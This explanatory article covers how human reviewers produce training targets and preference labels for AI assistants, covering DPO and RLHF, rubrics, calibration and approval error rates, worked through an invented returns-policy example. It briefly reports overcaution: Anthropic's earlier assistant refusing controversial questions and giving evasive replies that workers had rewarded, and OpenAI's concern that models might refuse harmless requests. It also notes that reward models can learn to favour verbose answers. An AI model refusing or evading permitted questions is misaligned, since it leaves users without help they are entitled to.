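# Human Review of Training Answers and Preference Labels

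## How human judgements become training data

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude starts out as a language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to predict how a passage continues. At that stage it makes a poor assistant. It may follow a customer's question with another question, because many web pages do. Developers therefore train it further, in a phase called post-training, partly on material from people who write answers, correct them, or say which of two is better. Sources call these people annotators, labellers or raters. "Reviewer" covers anyone who judges, edits, approves or rejects an answer, or compares two.

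Human reviewers' work yields two kinds of training data. A target is an answer that the model learns to reproduce. A preference label records a judgement that one of two answers to the same prompt (the text the model has to respond to) is better, and sometimes how much better. Treating the winner of a comparison as a target can cause problems, as the following invented example shows.

### The headphones

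A shop takes back opened goods for 14 days and unopened goods for 30. A customer asks whether they can return opened headphones after 20 days and requests a two-sentence answer. Answer A reads: "Thank you for your question. We take back opened goods for 14 days. You opened your headphones and have had them for 20. So we cannot take them back." Answer B reads: "Yes, you can still return them. Our return period is 30 days."

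B is short, but it is wrong and may send the customer on a wasted trip. If the shop ranks correctness above length, a reviewer is right to record a preference for A, which is correct but too long. The shop still would not want an assistant to learn from A to write four sentences when a customer asks for two.

A reviewer can repair A by cutting it to "No, we take back opened goods only within 14 days. You have had your headphones for 20." This version can become an approved target, which means that a reviewer has accepted its exact current text under a named version of the rubric, the written criteria for the job. The approval does not cover the four-sentence draft, and it lapses after any later edit, even the addition of a friendly opening line.

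An answer can also be fit to imitate and still lose a comparison. The repaired answer, for example, may lose to an equally correct two-sentence reply with a warmer tone. A comparison ranks answers but doesn't show which ones are acceptable. The researcher Nathan Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the winning answer is often only better than the alternatives shown, and that sometimes every answer in the comparison is wrong.

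### What training does with each label

Supervised fine-tuning adjusts a model so that a target answer becomes more probable given a prompt. Each token in the answer, a word or part of a word, has a penalty equal to the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it. If the model gives the opening token "No" a probability of 0.2 after reading the customer's question, the penalty is about 1.6. At a probability of 0.5, it would be about 0.7. Training changes the model's internal numbers to reduce these penalties across the answer (a loss mask marks which tokens count). The penalty is calculated the same way for A's correct verdict and its surplus sentences, so fine-tuning on A teaches the model both.

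This procedure has no way to include a worse answer. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide to language models for researchers, notes that fine-tuning teaches a model how to respond to instructions, but not which responses are better than others. Comparisons provide that information, and developers use them in two main ways.

In the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a separate reward model to score answers, so that preferred answers tend to score higher than the ones they beat. The assistant then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and further training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The newer method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains the assistant directly on the pairs of answers, without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, using a frozen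 copy of the starting model as the baseline. Because only the relative change counts, DPO can meet its objective by making the rejected answer less likely instead of making the preferred one more likely, so it commits the assistant to the preferred answer less strongly than training on that answer alone would.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, notes that a ranking holds less information than the best answer would. A ranking can still be useful, because a person can often say which of two answers is safer or more helpful without being able to write the ideal one. The missing information matters when neither answer is good. According to the survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), preference training on a fixed set of pairs mostly shifts probability among answers that the model can already produce. If the shop's assistant almost never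 writes a correct reply in two sentences, choosing between A and B gives it no example of one, but the repaired answer does.

A preference label alone also doesn't record the reason for the choice. In the headphones pair, the correct answer is also the longer one. A reward model trained on many such pairs, and few in which the shorter answer is preferred, could learn to reward length. Lambert lists verbosity among the biases that pass from preference data into models.

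OpenAI made this sequence popular with InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, and kept the two products separate. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and assembled two datasets. One had about 13,000 prompts with answers written by people, for fine-tuning, and the other had 33,000 prompts with rankings, for the reward model. Each ranking covered four to nine answers, which gives 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. The final stage used 31,000 prompts without human labels, because the reward model supplied the scores. Reviewers preferred the answers of the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. A separate group of reviewers, who had produced none of the training data, also preferred the new models to GPT-3 at about the same rate.

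Later work often merges the two. Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, follow the original DPO recipe and build their fine-tuning set from the "chosen" answer of each preference pair. This is sensible for an experiment, since both training stages then use the same data and budget. It may do little harm where most chosen answers are good. But the recipe includes no check that they are, so A would go into the fine-tuning set as an answer to imitate.

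### From prompt to training set

The chip maker Nvidia has documented the stages of one collection of human comparisons in unusual detail. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes how more than 6,400 annotators in 77 countries and regions produced about 40,000 labelled comparisons.

A reviewer's work begins with a prompt. Wang and colleagues took theirs from two public collections of real conversations with chatbots. OpenAI used its customers' requests and prompts that its contractors made up, and told the contractors to skip prompts whose purpose was very unclear. A reviewer also needs the facts behind the prompt. Without the shop's returns policy on the screen, B looks like the better answer. Annotators in the search-engine project described in *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (2026) therefore see retrieved reference notes next to the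 answers they judge.

The next step is to collect draft answers. For HelpSteer3-Preference, two different models from a pool of 17 answered each prompt. A developer training its own assistant has reason to use drafts from that assistant or a closely related model, because models write differently and comparisons help most when they concern the kind of answer the assistant actually gives. A person may write a target answer from scratch or edit a draft.

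Before anyone judges the answers, the developer sets a rubric that specifies what to look for, which verdicts a reviewer may give, and which criteria take priority when they conflict. The headphones verdict depends on that order of priority. If the rubric put length first, the same two answers would get the opposite label.

Next, a reviewer either checks a single answer against the rubric or compares two. Wang and colleagues had three to five people judge each pair independently, on a scale from the first response being much better to the second being much better, with no midpoint. Each person also justified their choice in a sentence or two. Reviewers could instead mark both responses as invalid. This option flags pairs in which both answers are hopeless, but it probably wouldn't rule out answer A, since a correct answer can be long and still be valid.

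In the search-engine project's more exact method, annotators judge each answer alone before comparing the two, using what the project calls bottom-line constraints, which include factual grounding, safety and format. In the headphones example, A passes on facts and fails on format, B does the reverse, and A wins the comparison. The project records each of these results separately, so a later reader can tell whether the winner was acceptable. When OpenAI's reviewers evaluated InstructGPT, they similarly recorded a quality score from 1 to 7 and, separately, whether the answer met an explicit constraint in the instruction, such as a maximum number of paragraphs.

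When several people judge the same item and disagree, the developer has to turn their answers into one label. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) mentions majority rule and Condorcet ranking, which orders answers by their head-to-head results. The developer can also use adjudication, in which another reviewer decides. Wang and colleagues discarded every pair that anyone had marked as having no valid response and kept the three closest judgements on each of the rest. They then discarded pairs where those three were still far apart and averaged the three judgements on each remaining pair.

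The record of each judgement should show what the reviewer saw, what they decided and which rubric they used, but many records hold much less. According to *REALM* (2026), a paper on training from unreliable annotations, most fine-tuning pipelines take a majority vote and discard the annotators' identities, so a later user cannot tell a careful specialist's label from a careless annotator's.

Someone selects the training set only at the end. Wang and colleagues released the pairs that averaged to a tie but left them out of reward-model training. For the shop, the pair "A over B" can go into the preference data and the repaired answer into the fine-tuning data. A itself should appear only in the preference data.

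### Where developers still pay for human labels

Much of this work no longer needs a person. When a program can test an answer, developers use one to check whether a maths solution is right, whether code runs, or how many sentences the answer contains. Lambert describes how developers build preference pairs from such checks, in which an answer that obeys a constraint is preferred to one that doesn't. Where no such test exists, another language model can act as the judge.

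Banerjee and colleagues estimate that a human-labelled comparison costs about $1.30, while one that a model both generates and judges costs between one and two cents. They trained three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on human and synthetic data, spending the same amount on each type. At equal cost, human data never produced better results than synthetic data. On general helpfulness, human data did surpass the best synthetic result for two of the three models, but only at $13,000, whereas synthetic data had produced most of its improvement within a few hundred dollars. On summarising, human data never caught up.

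These results may make synthetic data look slightly better than it is. The $1.30 is an estimate from an earlier project, not the cost of these datasets. The one or two cents exclude the earlier instruction training of the model that wrote the synthetic answers. A language model also judged the final contest. It agreed with two human checkers about as often as they agreed with each other, though on only 50 comparisons per task. Still, the price gap is roughly a hundred to one, so even if these estimates are well off, the economic case for models looks strong for ordinary comparisons at small scale.

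*Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes how one developer divided the work between people and models when assembling over 100,000 preference pairs for its small language model. An in-house reward model scored the writing samples. People constructed and labelled the pairs on following instructions, an area where the report names length control as a success, so they would have handled the headphones problem. For refusals of unsafe requests, the developer compared human-written answers with ones the model produced under special instructions, and adopted the model's.

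Demand for human work has meanwhile moved towards tasks that are harder to automate. Lambert sees human effort going mainly into writing prompts and tasks at the edge of what models can do. Wang and colleagues observed in 2025 that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring specialists to annotate data, despite having the strongest models. Mercor, a start-up that sells training data to AI companies, pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). That averages about $133 each. In *Should an AI Hater Take Cash from an AI Firm?* (2026), the science writer John Horgan reproduces a Mercor recruiting email that offers generalists work writing prompts and reference answers and grading model output.

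*他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese-language feature from 凤凰网, describes a Mercor contractor who joined several hundred people writing prompts, then ideal answers, then detailed lists of what made those answers ideal. Each task took hours, and other workers then reviewed it. According to the feature, AI companies pay professionals to write these lists because software can test code, but no objective test exists for a financial analysis or a piece of advertising copy. The lists record human judgement as criteria, which a machine may later apply many thousands of times.

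The share of current training data that comes from people is not public. Lambert writes that the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown, and that as of 2026 no open model has come with fully open human preference data and the methods behind it. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on what they disclose. The average score for data acquisition was 31%, with IBM at 100%, Google at 33%, Anthropic at 25% and OpenAI at 8%. This score also covers web crawling and licensed text, so it is only a rough guide to how much developers disclose about human labels, but its indicators do include data workers' instructions and pay. Partnership on AI, a non-profit organisation, reports that model providers have published no research on the risks of worker abuse and labour sourcing.

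The labeling instructions are especially hard to find. Lambert says in a 2026 lecture, *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, that outsiders normally don't see them. OpenAI published the full set for InstructGPT in 2022, but the document later disappeared. Lambert recovered a copy and keeps it online.

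## The rubric that limits what reviewers judge

The headphones verdict depends on how the shop ranks correctness against length. If the shop wants a label to mean the same thing whoever gives it, the rubric has to state that ranking before anyone starts work.

Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, list four properties of a rubric for language models. Its author states the criteria in words, organises them, keeps them independent of one another, and phrases them so that different people can check them and reach the same result. A bounded rubric adds firm limits: a fixed list of criteria, a fixed set of answers for each, and an order of priority for when they conflict. The reviewer judges nothing else. ("Bounded rubric" is a descriptive phrase, not an established technical term.)

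### A rubric for the shop

The shop could fit its rubric on a card.

| Priority | Criterion | Allowed answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Accuracy | Is every statement about returns correct under the shop's policy? | Yes, no |
| 2. Instructions | Does the answer keep to the length and format the customer asked for? | Yes, no |
| 3. Style | Is the answer polite and easy to follow? | Yes, no |

The reviewer works down the list and prefers the answer that does better on the first criterion where the two differ. If they don't differ on any criterion, the result is a tie. The reviewer may consult only the customer's message and the returns policy. The reviewer sends any item that the policy doesn't settle to the shop's manager, and skips any message that makes no sense.

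Answer A passes on accuracy and style, and answer B passes on instructions and style. If the rubric ranks accuracy first, A wins. Without an order of priority, two reviewers can both follow the rubric and reach different results. One who counts passes gets two each and calls it a tie, while one who cares most about the customer's request picks B.

In *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (2026), experts wrote rubrics under rules that would also suit the shop. No two criteria could penalise the same mistake, and together the criteria had to cover everything a perfect answer needs. The experts also had to split any criterion that joined two requirements with "and", because a question such as "Is the answer correct and short?" has no clear reply when an answer is correct but long.

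The answers a rubric allows limit which differences a label can record. Chen and colleagues distinguish holistic rubrics, which give one overall verdict, from analytic rubrics, which score each quality separately, and atomic rubrics, which reduce every criterion to yes or no. The shop's card is atomic. If a reviewer uses it to compare the repaired answer with an equally correct but warmer two-sentence reply, both pass every criterion and tie. A shop that cares about warmth would have to let reviewers say which answer is warmer.

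Some criteria depend on facts that no reviewer can look up. Ouyang and colleagues at one stage asked reviewers whether an answer was "potentially harmful", but dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how people would use the text. They instead asked narrower questions that a reviewer can answer by reading the text, such as whether it denigrated a protected class or contained violent content.

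Worked examples show how a criterion applies to borderline cases. In one example from OpenAI's instructions on truthfulness, a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail. The reply "It's not totally clear" counts as misleading, because a truthful answer would reject the premise.

Finally, reviewers need an alternative to guessing when they don't know which label is right, because nobody can later tell a guess from a considered label. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (Lv, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), 16 people compared long research reports written by AI systems. Any of them could flag a pair as outside their expertise, and the pair then went to someone else. OpenAI answered its reviewers' questions in a shared chat room.

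### How often the order of priority matters

An order of priority matters only when criteria favour different answers. In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens in two public collections of human safety comparisons. They used GPT-4o to judge which answer in each pair better fitted each of 21 general principles for chatbots. In 15–20% of pairs, at least two principles favoured different answers. In the rest, either the principles agreed or none favoured either answer.

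Better wording can't remove the problem entirely. Buyl and colleagues point out that more specific principles conflict less often but may leave more pairs to which no principle applies. For those pairs, the reviewer can choose for any reason.

When nobody has written an order down, reviewers supply their own. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) describes each comparison as a small act of interpretation, in which the reviewer decides which principle gives way in the case at hand. Buyl and colleagues offer a way to recover that hidden order from the labels. For two principles, they take all the pairs on which the two conflict and calculate the share in which the reviewer sided with the first:

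supremacy of accuracy over instructions = conflicts in which the reviewer chose the accurate answer ÷ all conflicts between accuracy and instructions

Suppose the shop finds 50 pairs in which only one answer is accurate and only the other follows the customer's instructions. If reviewers chose the accurate answer in 48 of them, the supremacy of accuracy is 0.96. Under the shop's card it should be 1, so it's worth checking whether the other two labels are mistakes or cases that the card's author didn't foresee.

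Under a strict order of criteria, one trivial slip about returns could make an otherwise excellent answer lose. Lv and colleagues therefore asked for an overall judgement and used their order (alignment with the request, then usefulness, completeness and coherence) only as a tie-breaker when the criteria disagreed. They set no fixed weights because they wanted the labels to capture how people trade these qualities off. But if reviewers apply the order every time the criteria disagree, the labels will show little about how people weigh them.

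### Two approaches from 2022

In 2022, OpenAI and Anthropic both described their instructions to reviewers, and they had made nearly opposite choices. The documents are a poor guide to how either company works today, but they show the drawbacks of each choice.

OpenAI defined three criteria, helpful, truthful and harmless, and gave examples of each. In the final evaluations of InstructGPT, truthfulness and harmlessness usually mattered more than helpfulness. Reviewers could still prefer a much more helpful answer that was only slightly less truthful or harmless, unless the task was high-stakes, such as medical or legal advice. If two answers were about equally helpful but flawed in different ways, reviewers ranked the one more likely to harm the user lower, or recorded a tie if that was unclear. For borderline cases, OpenAI told reviewers to ask themselves which answer they would rather get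 from a customer assistant.

Under these rules A easily beats B, because B is more than slightly wrong. But when OpenAI was collecting the training labels, it had ranked helpfulness first, and that order makes the headphones pair harder to judge. OpenAI's definition of helpfulness includes both solving the user's problem and avoiding overlong replies, so a reviewer could argue for either answer.

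The change also meant that OpenAI trained InstructGPT on one order of priority and tested it on another. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged this and explained that putting truthfulness and harmlessness first in training would have required the model to refuse some requests, which they had not worked out how to do well. Different applications carry different risks, and a model might learn to refuse harmless requests too. These are fair reasons, but anyone who reuses the training labels should know that they reflect an order of priority OpenAI did not want in the end.

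Anthropic largely let its workers decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) explain in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that they wanted to test a training method, not define those words. They hoped that varied data and the wisdom of the crowd would give as good a return as a smaller dataset with more checking. They avoided some conflicts between the criteria by collecting separate datasets. In one, workers chose the more helpful answer. In the other, workers tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour and chose the more harmful answer.

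The workers did get some guidance. Anthropic told them that lying isn't helpful and that they should reward only honest answers, but did not expect much fact-checking. As a result, workers often preferred answers with web links that didn't work. On about 320 comparisons, Anthropic's researchers and the workers agreed only about 63% of the time, where coin tosses would give 50%. (OpenAI's reviewers agreed with one another more often, but on different prompts.)

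However, Anthropic's largest reward model, trained on the workers' labels, agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the workers did. One likely explanation is that the workers' individual quirks partly cancel out over many thousands of labels.

A habit that most workers share does not cancel out across their labels. *Constitutional AI*, a paper from later in 2022, reported that Anthropic's earlier assistant often refused to answer controversial questions and could get stuck giving evasive replies, because workers had rewarded evasiveness in response to harmful requests. The design of the second dataset probably contributed. Its reviewers only had to pick the more harmful of two answers, which would rarely be the evasive one, and no criterion penalized an answer for being unhelpful.

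### Criteria that work and criteria that don't

A detailed rubric doesn't help if it contains the wrong details. The clearest evidence comes from *RubricBench*, for which Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) assembled 1,147 pairs of answers with known human preferences. They deliberately kept difficult pairs, including many in which the worse answer was much longer, better formatted or more confident in tone.

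For each prompt, two experts independently wrote a list of yes-or-no criteria, and a senior reviewer merged the lists, keeping only what both supported. The final rubrics have two to ten items. The experts wrote their lists without seeing the answers, so they could not pick criteria to suit an answer they already liked.

Zhang and colleagues then drew 100 pairs at random and had two experienced annotators choose the better answer in each, once with the human-written rubric and once with a rubric written by Google's model Gemini. The annotators' choices matched the known preference 92.0% of the time with the human rubrics and 61.0% with Gemini's, which is not far above guessing. When Gemini judged the same pairs, its choices matched 83.0% of the time with the human rubrics and 54.0% with its own.

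The study is small, with two annotators and 100 pairs, but sampling error is unlikely to explain a 31-point gap. The difference might be smaller on ordinary pairs, and newer models may write better rubrics. The study shows that a bad rubric can make competent people judge worse, but it doesn't show that a human-written rubric improves on unaided human judgement, because it had no condition without a rubric.

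For example, in one prompt a user asks what the savings will be on 120,000 over 30 years, without giving an interest rate. The human-written rubric requires the answer to include a request for the missing rate. The model-written rubric checks the arithmetic, so it rewards an answer that assumes 3% and penalises one that requests the rate.

Even good criteria gave wrong results when a model judge ignored their relative importance. In one case, the prompt required a real American football quarterback and a screenplay format. The judge identified that both answers failed the quarterback requirement, then chose between them by counting the criteria each one met. In another case, both answers met every criterion and the rubric had no rule for ties, so the judge added a new criterion to choose between them.

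People can write poor criteria too. *Omni-Reward* (Jin, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test for reward models covering text, images, video, audio and 3D objects. Three doctoral students wrote the criteria for each item in their own words. The team then discarded 23% of the samples because the criteria were too vague or too specific, and another 15% because the annotators could not agree on the better answer. That left 3,725 pairs.

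For the shop, the criterion "The answer should be good" would be too vague to settle anything, while "The first sentence should contain the words 'opened goods'" would be so specific that it would fail good replies. The 23% depends on where the team drew the line, but it is high given that the annotators also wrote the paper. A developer who skips this check could blame reviewers for disagreements that the criteria caused.

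### What a tight rubric leaves out

The main objection to bounded rubrics is that they increase agreement among reviewers by leaving out things that matter. This objection applies to the shop's own card. Every reviewer would pass the reply "No, sorry. You cannot return them." because it is accurate, polite and two sentences long, even though it doesn't tell the customer why. Training on such replies would teach the assistant to be curt.

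Some gains in agreement also come partly from the format. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) cites an experiment in which splitting judgements into yes-or-no questions raised average agreement among twelve model judges by 0.45, on a scale from 0 to 1. This is raw agreement, which tends to rise when there are fewer options. Two judges who answer at random agree half the time on a yes-or-no question but only a fifth of the time on a five-point scale. The judges' results still correlated strongly with human judgement, so the format is unlikely to account for the whole gain.

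*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes the objection harder to dismiss. In the study, practising lawyers assessed AI-written work on 30 realistic legal tasks, such as drafting counterarguments to a brief. The researchers had prompted Claude Opus 4.6 to write a version at each of three quality levels, so they knew the intended order. The lawyers scored some versions against detailed rubrics written by legal experts, and in other cases chose the better of two versions.

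The simple comparisons matched the intended order far better than the rubric scores did. Their average rank correlation with it was 0.908, against 0.150 for the rubric scores, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relation. The comparisons also took less than half the time. The gap was much smaller for individual judgements, where comparisons favoured the intended better version 66.9% of the time and rubric scores did so 54.2% of the time.

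Yang and colleagues suggest that rubrics miss qualities that experienced people recognise but find hard to list in advance, such as strategic judgement or persuasiveness. They also warn that reviewers can agree because they all respond to the same superficial cue.

However, the study changed two things at once. The lawyers who used rubrics scored one document at a time by adding and subtracting points, while the others compared two documents side by side, which people generally find easier. The results are therefore weak evidence about a rubric like the shop's, which guides a side-by-side comparison and ranks its criteria by priority instead of totaling points. The intended ranking of the documents also came from prompts, although a lawyer with more than 30 years' experience found the differences realistic.

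The best reply to the objection is that a developer can look for missing items. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) treats a rubric as a measuring instrument and recommends checking its content validity, meaning how well its items cover what it is supposed to measure. In one established method, a panel of experts judges whether each item is essential. This exposes unnecessary items more readily than missing ones. To find a missing item, the shop can try to write a bad answer that passes the whole rubric, as the curt reply does, and then add a criterion that the answer would fail, such as "Does the answer give the reason?"

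Adding criteria can improve accuracy. When Zhang and colleagues gave a Gemini model only two of the human-written criteria for each prompt, it picked the right answer 75.4% of the time. With eight, it reached 85.3%.

Reviewers can also help by recording why they chose an answer. Lv and colleagues required a reason of one to three sentences with every label and used these reasons for auditing. If the shop's reviewers keep mentioning warmth and warmth isn't on the card, the shop can consider adding it.

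A tight rubric therefore seems better for returns questions, because the shop can state most of what makes a reply good. Where quality is harder to put into words, it seems wiser to limit the rubric to faults that should rule an answer out and judge everything else by open comparison. Zhang and colleagues concede that yes-or-no lists may not capture quality in creative writing.

### Calibration

A rubric's author can't easily see which words other people will read differently. Calibration helps find them. Several reviewers independently judge the same small set of cases, then compare verdicts and discuss the cases where they disagree. The author rewrites whatever caused the disagreement, and the reviewers test the new wording on fresh cases.

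Suppose the shop's set includes this answer: "No. We take back opened goods only within 14 days. You have had yours for 20." One reviewer counts three sentences and fails it on instructions. Another doesn't regard "No." as a sentence and passes it. Neither has been careless, because the card doesn't define a sentence. The shop decides that a one-word "No." doesn't count, writes this on the card with the answer as a worked example, and rechecks the earlier labels that the change affects. (A version number on the card makes those easier to find.)

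The reviewers have to judge alone before they talk. Otherwise the more confident one may persuade the other, and the gap in the card may go unnoticed.

Lv and colleagues describe a stricter form of calibration. Each annotator judged 20 practice pairs for which the researchers had already agreed on the right answers. Before starting work, annotators had to match at least 80% of those answers and then discuss their results with the lead annotator. This was meant to align how annotators understood the four criteria, not to impose one taste, but it didn't test whether the researchers' own reading of the criteria was right.

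A test of this size is good at excluding people who guess, since someone tossing a coin would get 16 or more out of 20 right only about 0.6% of the time. It is much worse at separating adequate reviewers from good ones. Someone who matches the researchers on 75% of pairs in the long run would still pass about 41% of the time. The discussion afterwards may therefore be more useful than the score.

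The rubric, like the reviewers, has to be open to change. Ouyang and colleagues amended their instructions when they proved confusing or inconsistent. In Lv and colleagues' pilot studies, ties clustered on borderline pairs, which became the noisiest part of the data. The team removed the option to mark a tie, had at least three people judge each pair, and discarded pairs that still had no majority after a fourth person judged them.

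Reviewers can also become less accurate after they pass. Lv and colleagues hid practice pairs from the calibration set in every batch, making up 5% of each, and paused and retrained anyone whose accuracy on them fell below 80%. Reviewers might remember these pairs, so new ones would give a more reliable check, but researchers would have to agree on the right answer for each one.

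## Writing, editing and approving desired answers

Once reviewers interpret the rubric the same way, the shop can start building its set of target answers. A reviewer checks each draft against the rubric, then approves it, edits and approves it, or rejects it and explains why so that someone can try again.

### Two drafts under review

The reviewer reads the customer's message and the returns policy, then opens answer A, which fails only on length. The quickest repair is to delete the first and last sentences, which leaves "We take back opened goods for 14 days. You opened your headphones and have had them for 20." This is the right length, but the customer has to work out whether the answer is yes or no. The two-sentence repair given earlier avoids this by opening with "No". The reviewer checks the repaired text against the whole card before approving it, because shortening an answer can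 cause other problems.

Answer B has a more serious fault, though a reviewer could fix it by changing a few words: "No, you can no longer return them. Our return period for opened goods is 14 days." But this edit reverses the answer, so a reviewer who made it and approved the result would be approving their own verdict. It is safer to reject B with feedback such as "The customer has opened the headphones, so the 14-day limit applies. The length is right." The revised draft then goes through the same check.

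The number of changed words is therefore a poor guide to which edits need review by a second person, because a small change can take a lot of judgement and a large one may be mechanical. *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?* (Do, Mirani and colleagues, 2026) cites research on machine translation that found the same thing.

### How Meta reviewed answers for Llama 2

Meta described a procedure of this kind when it released Llama 2, a family of language models, in 2023. It is a historical example, and Meta may work differently now. According to Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *LLAMA 2*, annotators wrote both the prompts and the answers. Meta told them to be informative, truthful, relevant, clear and harmless, and to put harmlessness first when a prompt could lead to a problematic answer. A team of content managers then read the answers and could approve one only if it met four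 conditions:

1. It is consistent with the earlier conversation.
2. It follows the instructions in the prompt.
3. It has no errors of grammar, spelling or writing.
4. It does not promote or enable crime, danger to anyone or abuse, and is not sexually explicit.

Reviewers could correct an answer's grammar and spelling and improve its structure, cohesiveness and style before approving it. If an answer needed major changes, they had to reject it and write feedback on how to improve it. Under these rules, a reviewer could shorten A but should send B back.

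However, none of the four conditions requires the answer to be true. Answer B is consistent, follows the request for two sentences, contains no writing errors and causes none of the listed harms, so a reviewer using only this list would approve it. Meta asked its writers to be truthful, and its reviewers may well have rejected false answers too. The shop should still put accuracy on both the writer's list and the reviewer's.

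Meta also used four tests to choose its annotators.

| Test | What candidates did | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Timed sections on grammar, reading comprehension and writing style, 50 minutes in all | 90% on the first section to continue, then an average score of 4 on the other two |
| 2 | 42 questions on sensitive topics and on ranking answers, including two written answers | Agreement with Meta's criteria on 80% of answers, and 4 out of 5 for the writing |
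| 3 | 31 questions on grading answers and ranking answers to the same prompt | Agreement with Meta's team on more than 26 |
| 4 | Answers to at least 6 of 18 prompts | An average score above 4 for readiness for use |

The tests emphasize writing, which makes sense for people who have to write answers from scratch. An organization whose reviewers mostly check drafts would learn more from the third test. For that test, Meta first collected its own team members' responses, then passed candidates whose responses matched them at least 27 times out of 31 (87%). Like Lv and colleagues' practice pairs, this measures agreement with the team, not whether the team is right.

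How often a draft has to be sent back for revision depends on the difficulty of the work. *FINCH* (2025) is a collection of 172 finance and accounting tasks for testing AI systems, each with a reference answer. One expert created each task and typically two others reviewed it. One of the reviewers reviewed full time and created no tasks. About 40% of the tasks needed at least one revision, and more than 20 went through three or more rounds. The experts spent over 700 hours on this, or about four hours per task. A returns answer should take minutes, but the 40% revision rate suggests that even experts often don't get a reference answer right the first time.

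### Separating criticism from editing

In Meta's process, one reviewer could find a fault and fix it. Nvidia gave these jobs to different people when it built a companion to the preference dataset described earlier. In *HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), three to five annotators commented on each model-written answer. Each comment was two to ten sentences long and began with a rating on a five-step scale from "not helpful" to "perfectly helpful". The team set aside outlying judgements and sent the rest to a separate pool of annotators, who edited the answer to fit the comments.

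The team didn't give editors answers that most annotators had rated perfectly helpful, because there was nothing meaningful to improve, or answers that most had rated not helpful, because those needed a complete rewrite. The shop could similarly approve the best drafts unchanged, reject the worst and have its editors work only on the ones in between.

Early in the project, many editors ignored the comments they were given and changed whatever they thought needed changing. Wang and colleagues called these "bad edits" and had the tasks redone. In one example, a user had typed only "Tourism marriage", and a model had replied with a long explanation of destination weddings. One comment was that a separate point on "unique experiences" was unnecessary. The good edit removed that point and little else. The bad edit also removed a point about local economies, which nobody had criticised, and added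 advice on vendor prices and on marrying legally at home first.

When the researchers inspected a sample of these disagreements over unrequested changes, they found that the commenters were right more often than the editors, in some cases much more often. They suspected that incentives were the reason, because an editor who admits to a serious fault has to fix it, while a commenter loses nothing by pointing it out. The length of the edits fits this explanation, since deleting text is easier than writing it. Bad edits shortened answers by an average of 122 characters, while good edits lengthened them by about 33.

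The same incentive could affect the shop's reviewers. Approving a draft takes one click, whereas rejecting it means writing feedback, so reviewers paid per item earn more per hour by approving. The shop could pay by the hour instead, or have one person list the faults and another fix them.

Editors also wrote a summary of their changes. A language model compared the summary with each comment, and the team removed comments from the training example if the summary didn't address them. This improves the match between comments and edits, but it relies on the editor's account. An editor who writes "Cut to two sentences" may also have added an offer of store credit that the policy doesn't allow. Someone has to compare the old and new texts to catch that.

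### How much approval reduces errors

Suppose 10% of the shop's drafts are defective. A reviewer catches 80% of these and wrongly rejects 5% of the good ones. Out of 1,000 drafts, 100 are defective, and the reviewer lets 20 of them through. Of the 900 good drafts, 855 pass. The approved set therefore has 875 answers, of which 20, or about 2.3%, are defective.

In general, if d is the defective share of the drafts, c the share of defective drafts that the reviewer catches, and f the share of good drafts that the reviewer wrongly rejects, then

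defective share after approval = d(1 − c) ÷ [d(1 − c) + (1 − d)(1 − f)]

If the shop requires two approvals and the reviewers make their mistakes independently, (1 − c) and (1 − f) are each squared.

| Per 1,000 drafts | Before review | One approval | Two independent approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good answers | 900 | 855 | 812 |
| Defective answers | 100 | 20 | 4 |
| Defective share | 10% | 2.3% | 0.5% |

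The second approval removes most of the remaining defects, but the shop now loses 9.75% of its good answers instead of 5%. Almost half of the rejected drafts (88 of 184) are good. Reviewers are probably more likely to reject a correct answer to an unusual question than to a familiar one, and the assistant needs examples of both. The shop would recover many of the good drafts if someone looked again at those on which the two reviewers disagree.

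Draft quality matters as much as the review. If 30% of drafts were defective, about 8.3% of the answers approved by the same single reviewer would be defective.

The 0.5% depends on the two reviewers missing different defects. They often miss the same ones, because they use the same rubric, passed the same test and read the same plausible draft. Suppose no reviewer can see 10 of the 100 defects, perhaps because the returns policy on the screen is out of date. Each reviewer can still catch 80 of the other 90, which keeps the individual catch rate at 80%. But about 11 defective answers now pass both reviews instead of 4, and the defective share is about 1.3%. If both reviewers miss exactly the same 20 defects, the second review removes none of them and only rejects more good answers, which raises the defective share slightly, to 2.4%.

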